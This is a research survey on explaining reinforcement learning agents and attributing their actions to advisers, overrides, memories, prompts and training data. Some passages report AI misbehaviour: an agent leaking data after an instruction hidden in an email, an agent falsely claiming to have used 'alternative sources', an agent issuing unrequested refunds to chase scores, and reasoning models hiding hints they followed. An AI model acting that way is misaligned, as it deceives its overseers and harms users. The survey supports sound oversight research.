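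One method in *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the reward function's code and a description of the system, and asks it to split the function into named parts. An engineer could then rerun the trained agent and estimate a Q-value for each part. This would work for an adviser's bonus if the bonus has its own line in the code. If a person supplied the reward by pressing keys, the code contains at most a variable for the key press, so the engineer also needs a record of the presses.

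The method in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) needs only the total reward. A network predicts several parts that add up to it, and training encourages the parts to favour different actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, one part dominated when the submarine surfaced with divers and took on oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. The parts were unlabelled, so the researchers identified them by watching the game. If an adviser rewarded shooting, that reward would probably end up in the same part as the game's own points for sharks, because both favour the same actions. The method is therefore least likely to isolate an adviser's reward when the adviser agrees with the task.

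When the help comes from many people, a designer may also want to separate their contributions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which learn from people's judgements what reward to give. It splits the model's weights for each person into a shared term and a personal term. The method recovered personal preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, and they then applied it to two real collections of judgements. It requires knowing who made each judgement. It also divides the reward rather than the agent's expectations, so explaining an action would still require a Q-value for each term.

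### Separate learners and an aggregator

Multi-advisor reinforcement learning gives each part of a problem to its own learner. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call these learners advisors, although they belong to the system and are not outside sources of help. Each may observe only part of the state. At every step, each learner j sends its Q-values for all the actions to an aggregator, which weights them, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

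Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s₁, a) + w₂Q₂(s₂, a) + … + wₙQₙ(sₙ, a)

An observer who has the weights and the Q-values can see how much each learner contributed to the choice. Whether those contributions make sense depends on which future actions each learner's Q-values are based on. Suppose a robot can tidy the kitchen, tidy the hall or wait. Tidying either room earns 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.9, and each room has its own learner. If each learner's Q-values are computed as if that learner will choose the next action, waiting has a value of 0.9 for each. Waiting then has a total value of 1.8, compared with 1 for tidying either room, so the robot waits at every step.

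"It waited because it expected more reward that way" accurately describes the robot's choice, even though the expectation never comes true. Laroche and colleagues call a state where this happens an attractor. They found one in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruit and two ghosts, when they used a separate learner for each possible fruit position. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

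The remedy has the same form as the update in reward decomposition. Each learner predicts its reward assuming that the aggregator will choose the next action. Laroche and colleagues prove that this leads to the best overall policy if every learner sees the full state. A learner that sees only its own fruit has to guess the aggregator's choice, and the proof no longer applies, but the Pac-Boy player still did almost as well as possible. In a third approach, each learner predicts its reward as if all future actions were equally likely. This avoids attractors but makes the agent too cautious, because a random walk near a ghost or across a bridge often ends badly.

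Outside advisers could have their own tables in such a system. Their disagreements would then stay visible instead of cancelling out, and the aggregator's weights would show how the system resolved them. This extension is untested as a way of explaining assisted agents. In practice, the aggregator needs a value for every action, in comparable units, but a person usually just says "left", so the explanation would depend on how the designer converted such advice into numbers.

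### Relating an action to its causes

Dazeley and colleagues treat an agent's expectations as one part of explaining why it acts. Their Causal XRL (explainable reinforcement learning) Framework adapts Böhm and Pfister's psychological model of everyday explanations. A hospital delivery robot can illustrate the framework's seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Expectation | Staff want robots to keep out of the way in an emergency |
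| Perception | A doctor is running towards the robot |
| Disposition | The robot now gives safety priority over speed |
| Goal | Clear the corridor |
| Action | Move into a doorway |
| Event | A wheel slips on the wet floor |
| Outcome | The robot scrapes the door frame |

Expectations and perceptions affect the robot's disposition, its temporary set of priorities. The disposition affects the goal, which leads to an action and then an outcome. Events beyond the robot's control can cause an outcome directly or change its disposition and goal. An explanation can include only part of this chain. Dazeley and colleagues suggest starting with the most general relevant cause, such as what the staff expect, and giving more specific ones if the listener keeps asking.

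The framework can represent several kinds of outside help. Laws, business rules and ethical guidelines count as expectations. Passing a safety threshold can change the agent's disposition. A message from another agent, or an action by a human teammate, counts as an event. The framework can therefore express the explanation "I slowed down because the operator sent a warning, and I then gave priority to safety", whereas the success-probability methods cannot represent the operator.

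The framework separates outcomes that the agent intended from those that followed an uncontrolled event, which is often among the first things an investigator wants to know. But none of its seven categories is for the person accountable for the outcome. It classifies both the operator's warning and the wet floor as events, even though someone chose to send the warning. It also leaves out a designer who added a bonus, because the bonus has become part of the goal. To support accountability, each entry would also need the name of whoever supplied it.

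In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues found no work that explained a reinforcement learning agent's dispositions, the events that affected it or the expectations it was meeting. Most existing methods explained only what an agent perceived and which action it chose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 90 that explain single actions, 31 do so by expected outcomes. Most of these 31 predict a future state, and ten use rewards, eight of them through reward decomposition. These methods are established but still a minority, and there is little evidence on which works best, because only 55 of the 238 papers that deal directly with explaining such agents compare their method with another one.

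Saulières describes an approach by Fukuchi and colleagues that uses an expert's instructions both to train the agent and to explain its actions. To explain an action, the agent predicts the action's effects and chooses an instruction that matches them. The explanation is in words that people already use. But the match doesn't establish that the instruction led the agent to act, so the explanation may be plausible without being faithful.

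### When something else chose the action

When an override changes an agent's action, the agent's own expectation doesn't explain the new action, even if the expectation is accurate. Suppose a car estimates a 95% chance of arriving safely if it keeps its speed and 90% if it brakes, but the shield makes it brake. "It braked because that gave a 90% chance of arriving safely" may contain the right number, but it gives the wrong reason, because the car would have kept its speed without the shield. Dividing the 90% into named parts wouldn't help, since the parts would only describe the advantages of an action that the policy would not have chosen.

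A reader who compares the chosen action with the rejected one can tell that something is wrong, because 90% is less than 95%, but not what. Random exploration produces the same mismatch, and the robots in the six-room test explored a lot. At their temperature setting of 0.25, three actions with Q-values of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 have probabilities of about 40%, 33% and 27%. A robot choosing among them takes a lower-valued action about 60% of the time, and the explanation "because it had the best chance" is then false even if no adviser or shield influenced the choice.

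Overrides are also hard to fit into the framework by Dazeley and colleagues. Braking was not an action that followed from the car's own goal, but it wasn't an uncontrolled event like a slipping wheel either, since an engineer designed the shield to cause it. Recording it as an event would avoid blaming the car's policy but hide the engineer's decision.

A shield can affect an agent's expectations even when it doesn't override the agent. If the designer gives an unsafe proposal the reward that the safe substitute earned, the car learns that proposing to keep its speed usually ends well. Its 95% estimate is then the chance of arriving safely with the shield switched on. A passenger who heard only the percentage would attribute the result to the car's judgement, when it depended on the shield's braking.

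## Recording and testing which source led to an action

An agent's expectations explain only the actions its own policy chose, so another approach is to record every source that contributed to a decision and test the record by asking what the agent would have done without each source. In the braking example, the passenger would have learned the real reason from an entry showing that the policy preferred to keep its speed and that the shield substituted braking.

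### What a useful record holds

A useful record has at least four items for each step. An entry for the mountain car at the foot of the valley might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| The agent's own preferred action | Left, with probability 0.93 |
| The advice and its author | Left, from trainer 7 in episode 2 |
| The component that acted | Stored advice |
| The final action | Left |

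A reviewer needs the first item to tell whether the advice made a difference, and the author's name to ask what the trainer meant and whether the system attached the advice to the right state.

Some training methods already collect most of this for their own purposes. In *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained student agents with advice from a teacher agent that had learned a related task, such as a different Atari shooting game. The teacher advises only in states where its estimate of future reward is about the same for the new task as for the old one, and it advises less often as training goes on. For every step, the system stores the state, action, next state, reward and a flag that shows whether the teacher chose the action.

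The system needs the flag because the student is learning from actions it did not choose. To correct for this, the system divides the student's probability for the teacher's action by the teacher's own probability. If the teacher would fire with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.3, the ratio is one third, and the step counts for a third as much in the student's training. An investigator could also see from these probabilities that the student alone would have fired 30% of the time. Campbell and colleagues call the method interpretable because an observer can see exactly which actions the teacher advised in which states. The observer still has to guess why the teacher preferred those actions.

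### Why a log is not enough

Suppose the mountain car follows stored advice with probability 80% and otherwise makes an epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1. If the advice is "left" and "left" also has the highest Q-value, the log will list "advice" as the component that acted on about 80% of these steps. Yet without the advice, the car would still have gone left about 93% of the time (0.9 + 0.1/3). If "right" has the highest Q-value instead, the log will list "advice" equally often, but the advice will make a large difference to how often the car goes left.

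| Q-values favour | Steps logged as "advice" | Car goes left, with advice | Car goes left, without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Right | 80% | 80.7% | 3.3% |

The last two columns are counterfactual, describing what would have happened if one thing had been different. They give only a probability for any single step, because the agent doesn't randomly draw its own action when it follows advice. A designer could have the agent draw and log its own action at every step, even when the advice prevails. Each entry would then show whether the agent's own action matched the advised one.

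Removing one source at a time can also mislead when several sources would each have been enough to produce the action. If the stored advice is "left" and a shield rules out the other two actions, the car still goes left if an engineer removes only the advice or only the shield. The engineer would then conclude from these tests that neither mattered. To find out what the policy would have done alone, the engineer has to remove both. With ten sources, there are 1,023 possible combinations to remove.

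All these tests leave the Q-values unchanged. If "left" has the highest Q-value only because of earlier advice, switching the advice off for one step will not reveal that influence.

### Advice that comes with a reason

An adviser can supply a reason with each recommendation, so that both can be recorded. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the researchers first approximate the adviser, a trained neural network, with a decision tree. Each recommendation then comes with the path through the tree that led to it. In a rescue task, for example, the adviser might recommend that the medic heal a victim because the room contains one and no rubble is in the way.

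The student agent combines the paths it receives into its own tree. If this tree covers the current state, the student may follow the stored advice, with a probability that falls during training. If not, the teacher may give new advice if it has budget left. In all other cases, the student follows its own policy. A log of which of these three options the student took, together with the path, would show both which component chose the action and the teacher's reason.

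The reason also helps the student decide whether advice applies. In one test, the teacher had learned to rescue victims in a building without rubble, but the students worked in a building where an engineer robot had to clear rubble before a medic robot could reach anyone. In rooms with rubble, the students rejected any advice whose reason did not mention the rubble. The students reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes under each of four rules for when to give advice. Agents that trained from scratch or continued training from the old network did not do so consistently. In a robot-soccer task, however, advice with reasons was only slightly better than advice without them.

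The reasons come from the tree, though, and like other rules extracted from a network, they may be wrong even when the tree and the network choose the same action. The teacher can withhold advice only when their actions differ. Guo and colleagues designed the method with human students in mind, but left open whether people can understand the paths.

### Learning which adviser to trust

When several advisers disagree, the record also has to show how the agent chose between them. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), each agent has two tables. One contains the usual Q-values for actions, and the other estimates the reward the agent would get by following each adviser from a given state onward. Because several agents learn at once, both tables also take the other agents' actions into account. As in probabilistic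 policy reuse, the agent follows advisers often at first and eventually not at all.

The advisers' recommendations count as votes. The vote for an action is the highest value among the advisers who recommend it, plus the sum of its other supporters' values divided by the number of times the agent has visited the state. Suppose adviser A has a value of 6 and recommends "left", while B and C have values of 4 and 3 and recommend "right". If these values stay the same, "right" wins by 7 to 6 when the agent has visited the state once, but "left" wins by 6 to 5.5 after a second visit.

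| Visit to the state | Vote for "left" | Vote for "right" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Right |
| Tenth | 6 | 4 + 0.3 = 4.3 | Left |

The formula favours the majority in unfamiliar states and the best single adviser in familiar ones. On the first visit, removing either B or C would have changed the action, although the agent values both of them less than A. On the tenth visit, removing either one would not have changed the action. Because the same advice led to different actions, the log needs to include the agent's value for each adviser and the visit count as well as the recommendations.

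Such a log could also expose flaws in the voting rule. In a task like the mountain car, where every reward is negative, the advisers' values are negative too. Under the published formula, a second adviser's support would then lower an action's vote.

Subramanian and colleagues found that their agents learned to ignore bad advice. But an agent's trust in an adviser reflects past rewards, so readers can't tell from the table whether a particular recommendation was sound.

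### Hints as marked inputs

Removing a source is easiest when it has its own place in the agent's input. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) trained agents on small grid tasks, such as picking up an object at a described location. Every few steps, a language model receives a text map, the agent's recent actions and the task, and suggests the next action. The agent receives its ordinary observation, the suggestion, and a flag that is 1 when a suggestion is available and 0 when it isn't. The agent learns when to follow the suggestions through ordinary reinforcement learning.

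In principle, an engineer could take any decision by the trained agent, set the flag to 0, replace the hint with its neutral value and recalculate the action probabilities. If the probability of "forward" fell from 90% to 30%, the agent depended on the hint, whereas a fall to 88% would mean the hint had almost no effect. The altered input would also resemble most of the agent's training inputs, since the agent receives a hint only every fifth step.

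In the published comparison, agents trained with hints succeeded 29.5% of the time on the hardest task, and agents trained without them succeeded 17.2% of the time. Because these agents were trained separately, the difference measures the overall value of the hints, not whether a particular action depended on one. A hint in the log also doesn't prove that the agent followed it, because the researchers wanted the agent to be able to ignore bad suggestions. Only 73% of the 30 hints they checked matched the best action.

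### Tracing an action through a language model's history

An agent built on a language model receives nearly everything as text, including the user's request, tool results, retrieved memories and its own earlier notes. An engineer could remove each piece separately, but a long task may contain thousands of sentences. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-step search called agentic attribution.

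They introduce it with a customer-service agent that immediately issues a refund when a customer asks for an update on a delayed parcel. Nothing has failed and the customer may be pleased, so a search for errors would find nothing. The agent issued the refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores.

The search begins by replaying the history one component at a time. After each component, the method calculates how probable the language model now makes the action it eventually took. The gain from component i is

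gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the probability of a refund is 2% after the customer's question, 40% after the memory and 60% after the agent's own notes. The memory raises the natural log of this probability by 3.0 and the notes raise it by 0.4, so the search continues inside the memory.

It then scores each sentence s there in two ways. The "drop" is how much the log-probability of the action falls when the method removes s. The "hold" is the log-probability given s alone, minus the log-probability given everything up to that point. The hold matters when two sentences make the same point, because removing just one of them may change little. In the sum of the two scores, the term for the full text cancels:

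score(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | everything except s)

If a refund has a probability of 20% given only the sentence about high scores and 5% given only the rest of the text, the score is log 4, or about 1.4.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight other histories, all produced by the language model Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an agent was supposed to encourage extreme thrift but recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring sentence was the user's report that an expensive laptop had helped to earn $800. In another, an agent leaked private data, and the method traced the leak to an instruction hidden in an email. A third agent failed to find a report, claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual anyway. The method traced this to the user's request, which is evidence that the claim about alternative sources was false.

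Five people also marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among those kept 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. These figures fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the advantage is small. The test measures agreement with human judgement, which makes it better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

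The replay is also biased toward earlier sources. If a memory and a later tool result contain the same information, the memory gets most of the credit. The method finds an influential sentence, but it doesn't establish who wrote it or whether that person had the authority to direct the agent.

### Memories that lose their author

Many agents condense their past conversations into short notes, which may make it impossible to find out later who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the note "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have said so, or the claim may come from a document that the user never confirmed. Only the user's own statement should permit the agent to change the user's profile, but the note is identical in both cases. The researchers call this loss of information about the source "authority collapse", and it can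 happen even when the claim is true and nobody is attacking the system.

Their benchmark contains 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the user states the claim in only one. The researchers tested each of seven language models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from widely used systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim became a note that implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it stored none of these claims.

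The average rate is low partly because the models left out 74% of the unauthorised claims. They turned 17.8% into misleading notes and kept 8.2% with their status intact. In a separate test with neutral writing instructions, requiring the models to keep the claim raised the share of misleading notes from 21.6% to 55.8%. Asking them to keep the source as well reduced it to 9.9%.

The researchers then gave agents a ready-made note and a task that depended on it. The agents should have acted only if the user had authorised the claim.

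| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its source, plus a label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note with its source in words, plus the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the agents acted about equally often whether or not they had permission. Describing the source in words helped only a little, but a separate label helped a lot. These labels were correct by design, so the researchers also tested a complete system, which used a language model to identify the source of each note and then stored the matching label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, while correct completions stayed at about 40%. The researchers tested only one combination of models, which they chose because it had done well on a subset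 of the cases. On 70 pairs held back for testing, unauthorised actions fell from ten to zero, which is still compatible with a true rate of around 4%.

The labels also follow a simple policy that the user can authorise an action and a tool cannot. A company whose payroll system may legitimately issue instructions would need different labels. Still, the results are good evidence that a system should record a memory's author when it saves the memory, since neither the agent nor an investigator can recover the author from the memory alone.

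### Whether the agent's own account names its sources

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably mentioned the sources of an action, copying it into the record would be an easy way to list them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a user's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword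 count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not see the hint acknowledged.

The percentages depend on the checking method. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

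A more recent repeat, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A person designed nearly all of the experiments, and an automated system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. All thirty models still followed the hints, although Anthropic's reports on its own models had suggested that newer ones rarely use them. The models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 points. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

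That result is limited because the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions. The repeat also did not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and the choice of judge seems to explain part of the difference.

It also uncovered a problem with the counterfactual test. When the experimenters asked Claude Opus 4.1 again about questions it had got wrong, without any hint, it got about 31% right. A model may therefore switch to a correct hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes solved without a hint reduced the median gap from 34 points to 19. Anyone who tests a source by removing it should run the agent several times both with and without it.

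Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Dhoot (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared plain hints with hints that a model had to work out, for example by doing arithmetic with letters. Across 11 models, unacknowledged use of plain hints was between 3 and 38 points above the rate at which the models chose the same wrong answer without a hint. For the harder hints, it was at most 5 points above that rate, and models that followed one usually wrote out the calculation. Advice such as "go left" resembles a plain hint, so written reasoning is more likely to omit it than advice that a model has to work out.

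*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful. Giving models more room to write raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings, and a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if it is never named there. This is a fair objection to calling the whole text false, but an investigator who wants to know which adviser influenced an action needs the adviser's name, which an incomplete account may omit.

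Agents often receive advice through tools and stored memories, and their reasoning is less likely to disclose the influence of advice that arrives this way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They counted how often an answer followed the preference while the reasoning contained no decision to do so. In every model, this rate was 3 to 21 points higher when the same clue appeared in a tool's output. In all 15 models, the reasoning was also less likely to state the decision when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

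Asking the models to name their sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between user messages and tool outputs in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, this was mainly because they became less open about clues in the user's message. The surrounding software can instead log each tool result as it arrives, which doesn't depend on the model to mention the result.

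## Whether advice can be traced after the agent has learned from it

An investigator cannot use a log of the finished agent's decisions to identify advice that the agent absorbed during training. To find out how much that advice contributed to a later action, the investigator has to examine the training history. This is called data attribution, which means estimating how a trained system would differ if one item had been missing from its training data.

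### When the training data stay fixed

Attribution is easiest when a system learns from a fixed collection of examples. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. The direct way to measure one demonstration's effect is to delete it, retrain the robot and compare the results. An influence function avoids retraining by calculating how the trained policy would shift if that demonstration counted slightly less.

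Agia and colleagues estimate how much each demonstrated step raised or lowered the probability of the actions the robot later took. They then add these effects when the robot's attempt succeeded and subtract them when it failed. In a simulated benchmark, less than a third of the demonstrations, selected by the resulting scores, could be enough for state-of-the-art performance.

This calculation assumes that removing one demonstration leaves the others unchanged, which is true here because people recorded them all beforehand. A reinforcement learning agent, however, collects its own data. Each experience changes its policy, which affects what it does and experiences next. If early advice sends the mountain car up the left-hand hill, the training data will then include states that the car might otherwise have reached much later or never.

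### Two answers about one piece of advice

The question "What if the advice had been missing?" has two meanings, which Rege (2026) calls replay and intervention in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Both remove the effect of one experience. Replay then trains the agent on the same later data as before, while intervention lets the changed agent collect new data.

A small example, using Rege's learning rule, shows how far apart the answers can be. An agent chooses twice between "left" and "right", and p is its probability of choosing "left". The rule changes the log-odds of "left", log(p / (1 − p)), after each reward r:

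after "left": log-odds ← log-odds + ηr / p

after "right": log-odds ← log-odds − ηr / (1 − p)

Here η is the learning rate. Dividing by the action's probability gives more weight to rewards for rare actions, which compensates for how seldom the agent tries them.

Suppose p starts at 25%. The agent goes left, and an adviser's approval gives it a reward of 1. With η = 0.275, this raises p to 50%. On the second step, η is 1 and both actions earn a reward of 1. To remove the advice, suppose the agent received the approval but learned nothing from it, so p was still 25% before the second step.

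| | Chance of "left" on the second step | Final p after "left" | Final p after "right" | Average final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the advice | 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Replay without the advice | 50% | 94.8% | 8.1% | 51.4% |
| Intervention without the advice | 25% | 94.8% | 8.1% | 29.8% |

According to replay, the advice made the agent slightly less likely to end up going left, but according to intervention, it made the agent 20 percentage points more likely to do so. The results differ because replay gives the unadvised agent the advised agent's second steps, in which that agent went left half the time. On its own, the unadvised agent would have gone left only a quarter of the time and earned fewer rewards for going left.

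Rege proves that intervention and replay can give answers with opposite signs in a two-step problem of this kind. Someone who asks what the agent would have done without the advice usually means intervention, but an engineer can calculate only replay directly from a stored log.

### What a training log can recover

More replay does not generally reveal the effect of removing an experience. Rege constructs environments in which ordinary training looks identical and replay gives identical results for every possible later history. The environments differ only in how strongly a change in the agent would have altered its later data. That difference determines the effect of removing an experience, but no amount of replay can detect it.

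However, the logs do contain the answer if the agent affects its future data only through its actions and the engineer knows the learning rule and the action probabilities. The engineer weights each logged history by how much more or less likely it would have been without the advice. In the example, a second step to the left would have been half as likely without the advice (25% against 50%), and a step to the right 1.5 times as likely. Applying these weights to the two replay results gives 0.5 × (0.5 × 94.8% + 1.5 × 8.1%), or 29.8%, the same result as intervention.

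A human adviser can violate this condition, for example by watching a display of the agent's action probabilities and helping more when the agent looks unsure. Removing an early tip would then also change the later help, in a way that can't be determined from the log. An adviser who reacts only to the agent's visible moves doesn't violate the condition, because the log contains those moves.

The weighting also needs many logged histories that share the same beginning, but a single training run supplies only one. The logged agent must also have sometimes taken the actions that the unadvised agent would have taken.

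Replay is more trustworthy when the agent learns slowly. Rege proves that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that the policy never gives any action a probability close to 1. Halving a small learning rate therefore cuts the gap to roughly a quarter.

Retraining without the advice would avoid most of these assumptions, but doing so for every experience takes a lot of computation. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) describes how much training this requires for an agent that adds one experience to its memory per training step. Testing each experience separately takes the square of the original number of steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 10 billion.

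### Comparing gradients within one round

Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that need less computation. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed one in *A Snapshot of Influence* for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it, with a limit on how far each update can go. They examine one round at a time, which avoids the problem of changing data because the batch stays fixed within a round.

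Each record in the batch contains a state, the action taken, the reward and an estimate of the action's advantage. During training, each record's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the network's weights. Hu and colleagues compare this with the direction that would most increase a target quantity, by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For a network with two weights and a target direction of (2, 1), a record that pushes the weights by (1, 1) scores 3, which means it promotes the target, while one that pushes them by (−1, 0) scores −2, which means it works against the target.

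They use two targets. One is the log-probability of a given action in a given state, which suits questions such as "Why does the car slow down here?" The other is a proxy for the agent's total reward, and it is high when the policy gives high probability to actions with a positive estimated advantage and low probability to the rest.

With the first target, they followed how a simulated car learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed to work well or another action had seemed to work badly, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations where the car was also close behind another vehicle. Once the car had learned the behaviour, most scores settled near zero and were mostly noise. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up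 a two-part arm.

With the second target, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates. In Frozen Lake, for example, some gave the agent credit for moving away from the goal. Removing harmful records in every round let the agent match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task. Removing records at random made training worse, so the scores are useful for choosing which records to remove.

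They are less useful for tracing old advice. *BXRL* (2026) points out that the method measures a record's contribution only to the current round's update. Advice from an earlier round is no longer in the batch. An investigator who applied the method to the last round of the driving agent's training would find mostly noise, even though earlier records had taught the agent to slow down. Hu and colleagues write that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", mainly because it is difficult to track effects through data that the agent itself generates.

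### Following an experience through later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend attribution across rounds. In October 2026 they defined the quantity they wanted to estimate as

RL-LOO(z) = f(final policy without z) − f(final policy)

LOO stands for "leave one out", z is one use of one record in one update, and f is the target. The later data can change when z is left out, so leaving it out is a form of intervention.

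To estimate it without retraining, they calculate the small shift Δ in the network's weights that removing z would cause, and carry this shift forward through every later update:

new Δ = AΔ + BΔ₀

The first term, called the optimization effect, describes how the shift grows or shrinks as the network trains on the same later data. In the second term, Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the current round, when the agent collected its data. B converts this shift into the sampling effect, which is the effect of the different data that the shifted policy would have collected. After the last update, multiplying Δ by the gradient of the target gives the score. Leaving out B gives a version that needs less computation and, like replay, treats the later data as fixed.

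Checking such scores is difficult because removing one record usually changes the final policy less than chance does. For two simulated walking robots, Liu and colleagues therefore removed random groups of 4,096 records. For each of 100 groups, they retrained the agent 32 times without that group, letting it collect new data, and compared the average change with the group's summed scores. In Frozen Lake, they removed single records and used 256 retraining runs. The baseline is TracIn, the gradient comparison that Hu and colleagues had adapted. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the measured changes agree perfectly.

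| Task | Full version | Without the sampling effect | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, groups of records | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.055 |
| HalfCheetah, groups of records | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.138 |
| Frozen Lake, single records | 0.687 | 0.461 | 0.538 |

The new scores are better than TracIn's on both robots but still weak. A rank correlation of about 0.2 means they account for only 4% to 5% of the variation in the ranking. Noise in the retraining results may explain some of the low correlation. The tests also covered just two consecutive rounds, whereas advice may come hundreds of rounds before the action being explained.

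The sampling effect made no visible difference for the robots. In Frozen Lake, the full version had the highest average correlation, but the other two averages are each uncertain by about 0.16. Liu and colleagues measured a much higher learning rate in Frozen Lake than for the robots, which fits Rege's result about slow learning. They do not establish when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

They also used the less compute-intensive scores to filter training data over windows of up to five rounds. This reduced the experience needed to match ordinary training by an average of 42.8% across six tasks. Filtering can work even when scores are right only slightly more often than wrong, because errors about individual records partly cancel out. An explanation of one action can't rely on this, since it may depend on the score of a single record.

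### A planted habit with a known cause

A stricter test is to teach a system a habit on purpose and check whether attribution finds the examples that taught it. Nautiyal (2026) did this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* using BehaviorTrace, a set of testing tools published in October 2026. Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT".

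Nautiyal first trained the model on ten examples of the habit so that reinforcement learning would have something to reinforce. The model then trained for 1,000 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which it writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. For the first 200 steps only, a program acting as the adviser selected half of the responses at random and added 8 to the reward of any selected response that contained "QZXBT".

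The habit appeared in all three training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. At the end of training, the model produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. To confirm that the bonus could cause the habit, Nautiyal used an earlier, closely matched set of runs in which the bonus had continued throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses changed nothing.

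Each attribution method then had to pick out the responses that had received the bonus, choosing as many as had received it. Three of the methods compared gradients with the gradient of producing "QZXBT". A control used no information about the habit and ranked the responses only by the size of their gradients. The table shows the percentage of picks that were correct.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
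|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three targeted methods | 40.4 | 39.2 | 42.1 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Most recent responses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Highest possible score | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.1 |

Gradient size alone, the control, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. Without that control, the targeted methods would look successful, because they scored more than four times chance.

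It did so because under GRPO, responses to a prompt have zero gradient if they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps in which it was active tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning, not the responses that taught it the habit. Among early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was within about three points of chance, and so was random selection. The test's design caused this part of the failure, because all the responses in a step shared one recorded gradient.

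Nautiyal therefore also calculated a separate gradient for each response, using the model after 100 steps. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. The average log-probability that the model assigned to its own words, a simple measure of fluency, identified the habit at least as well as any gradient method.

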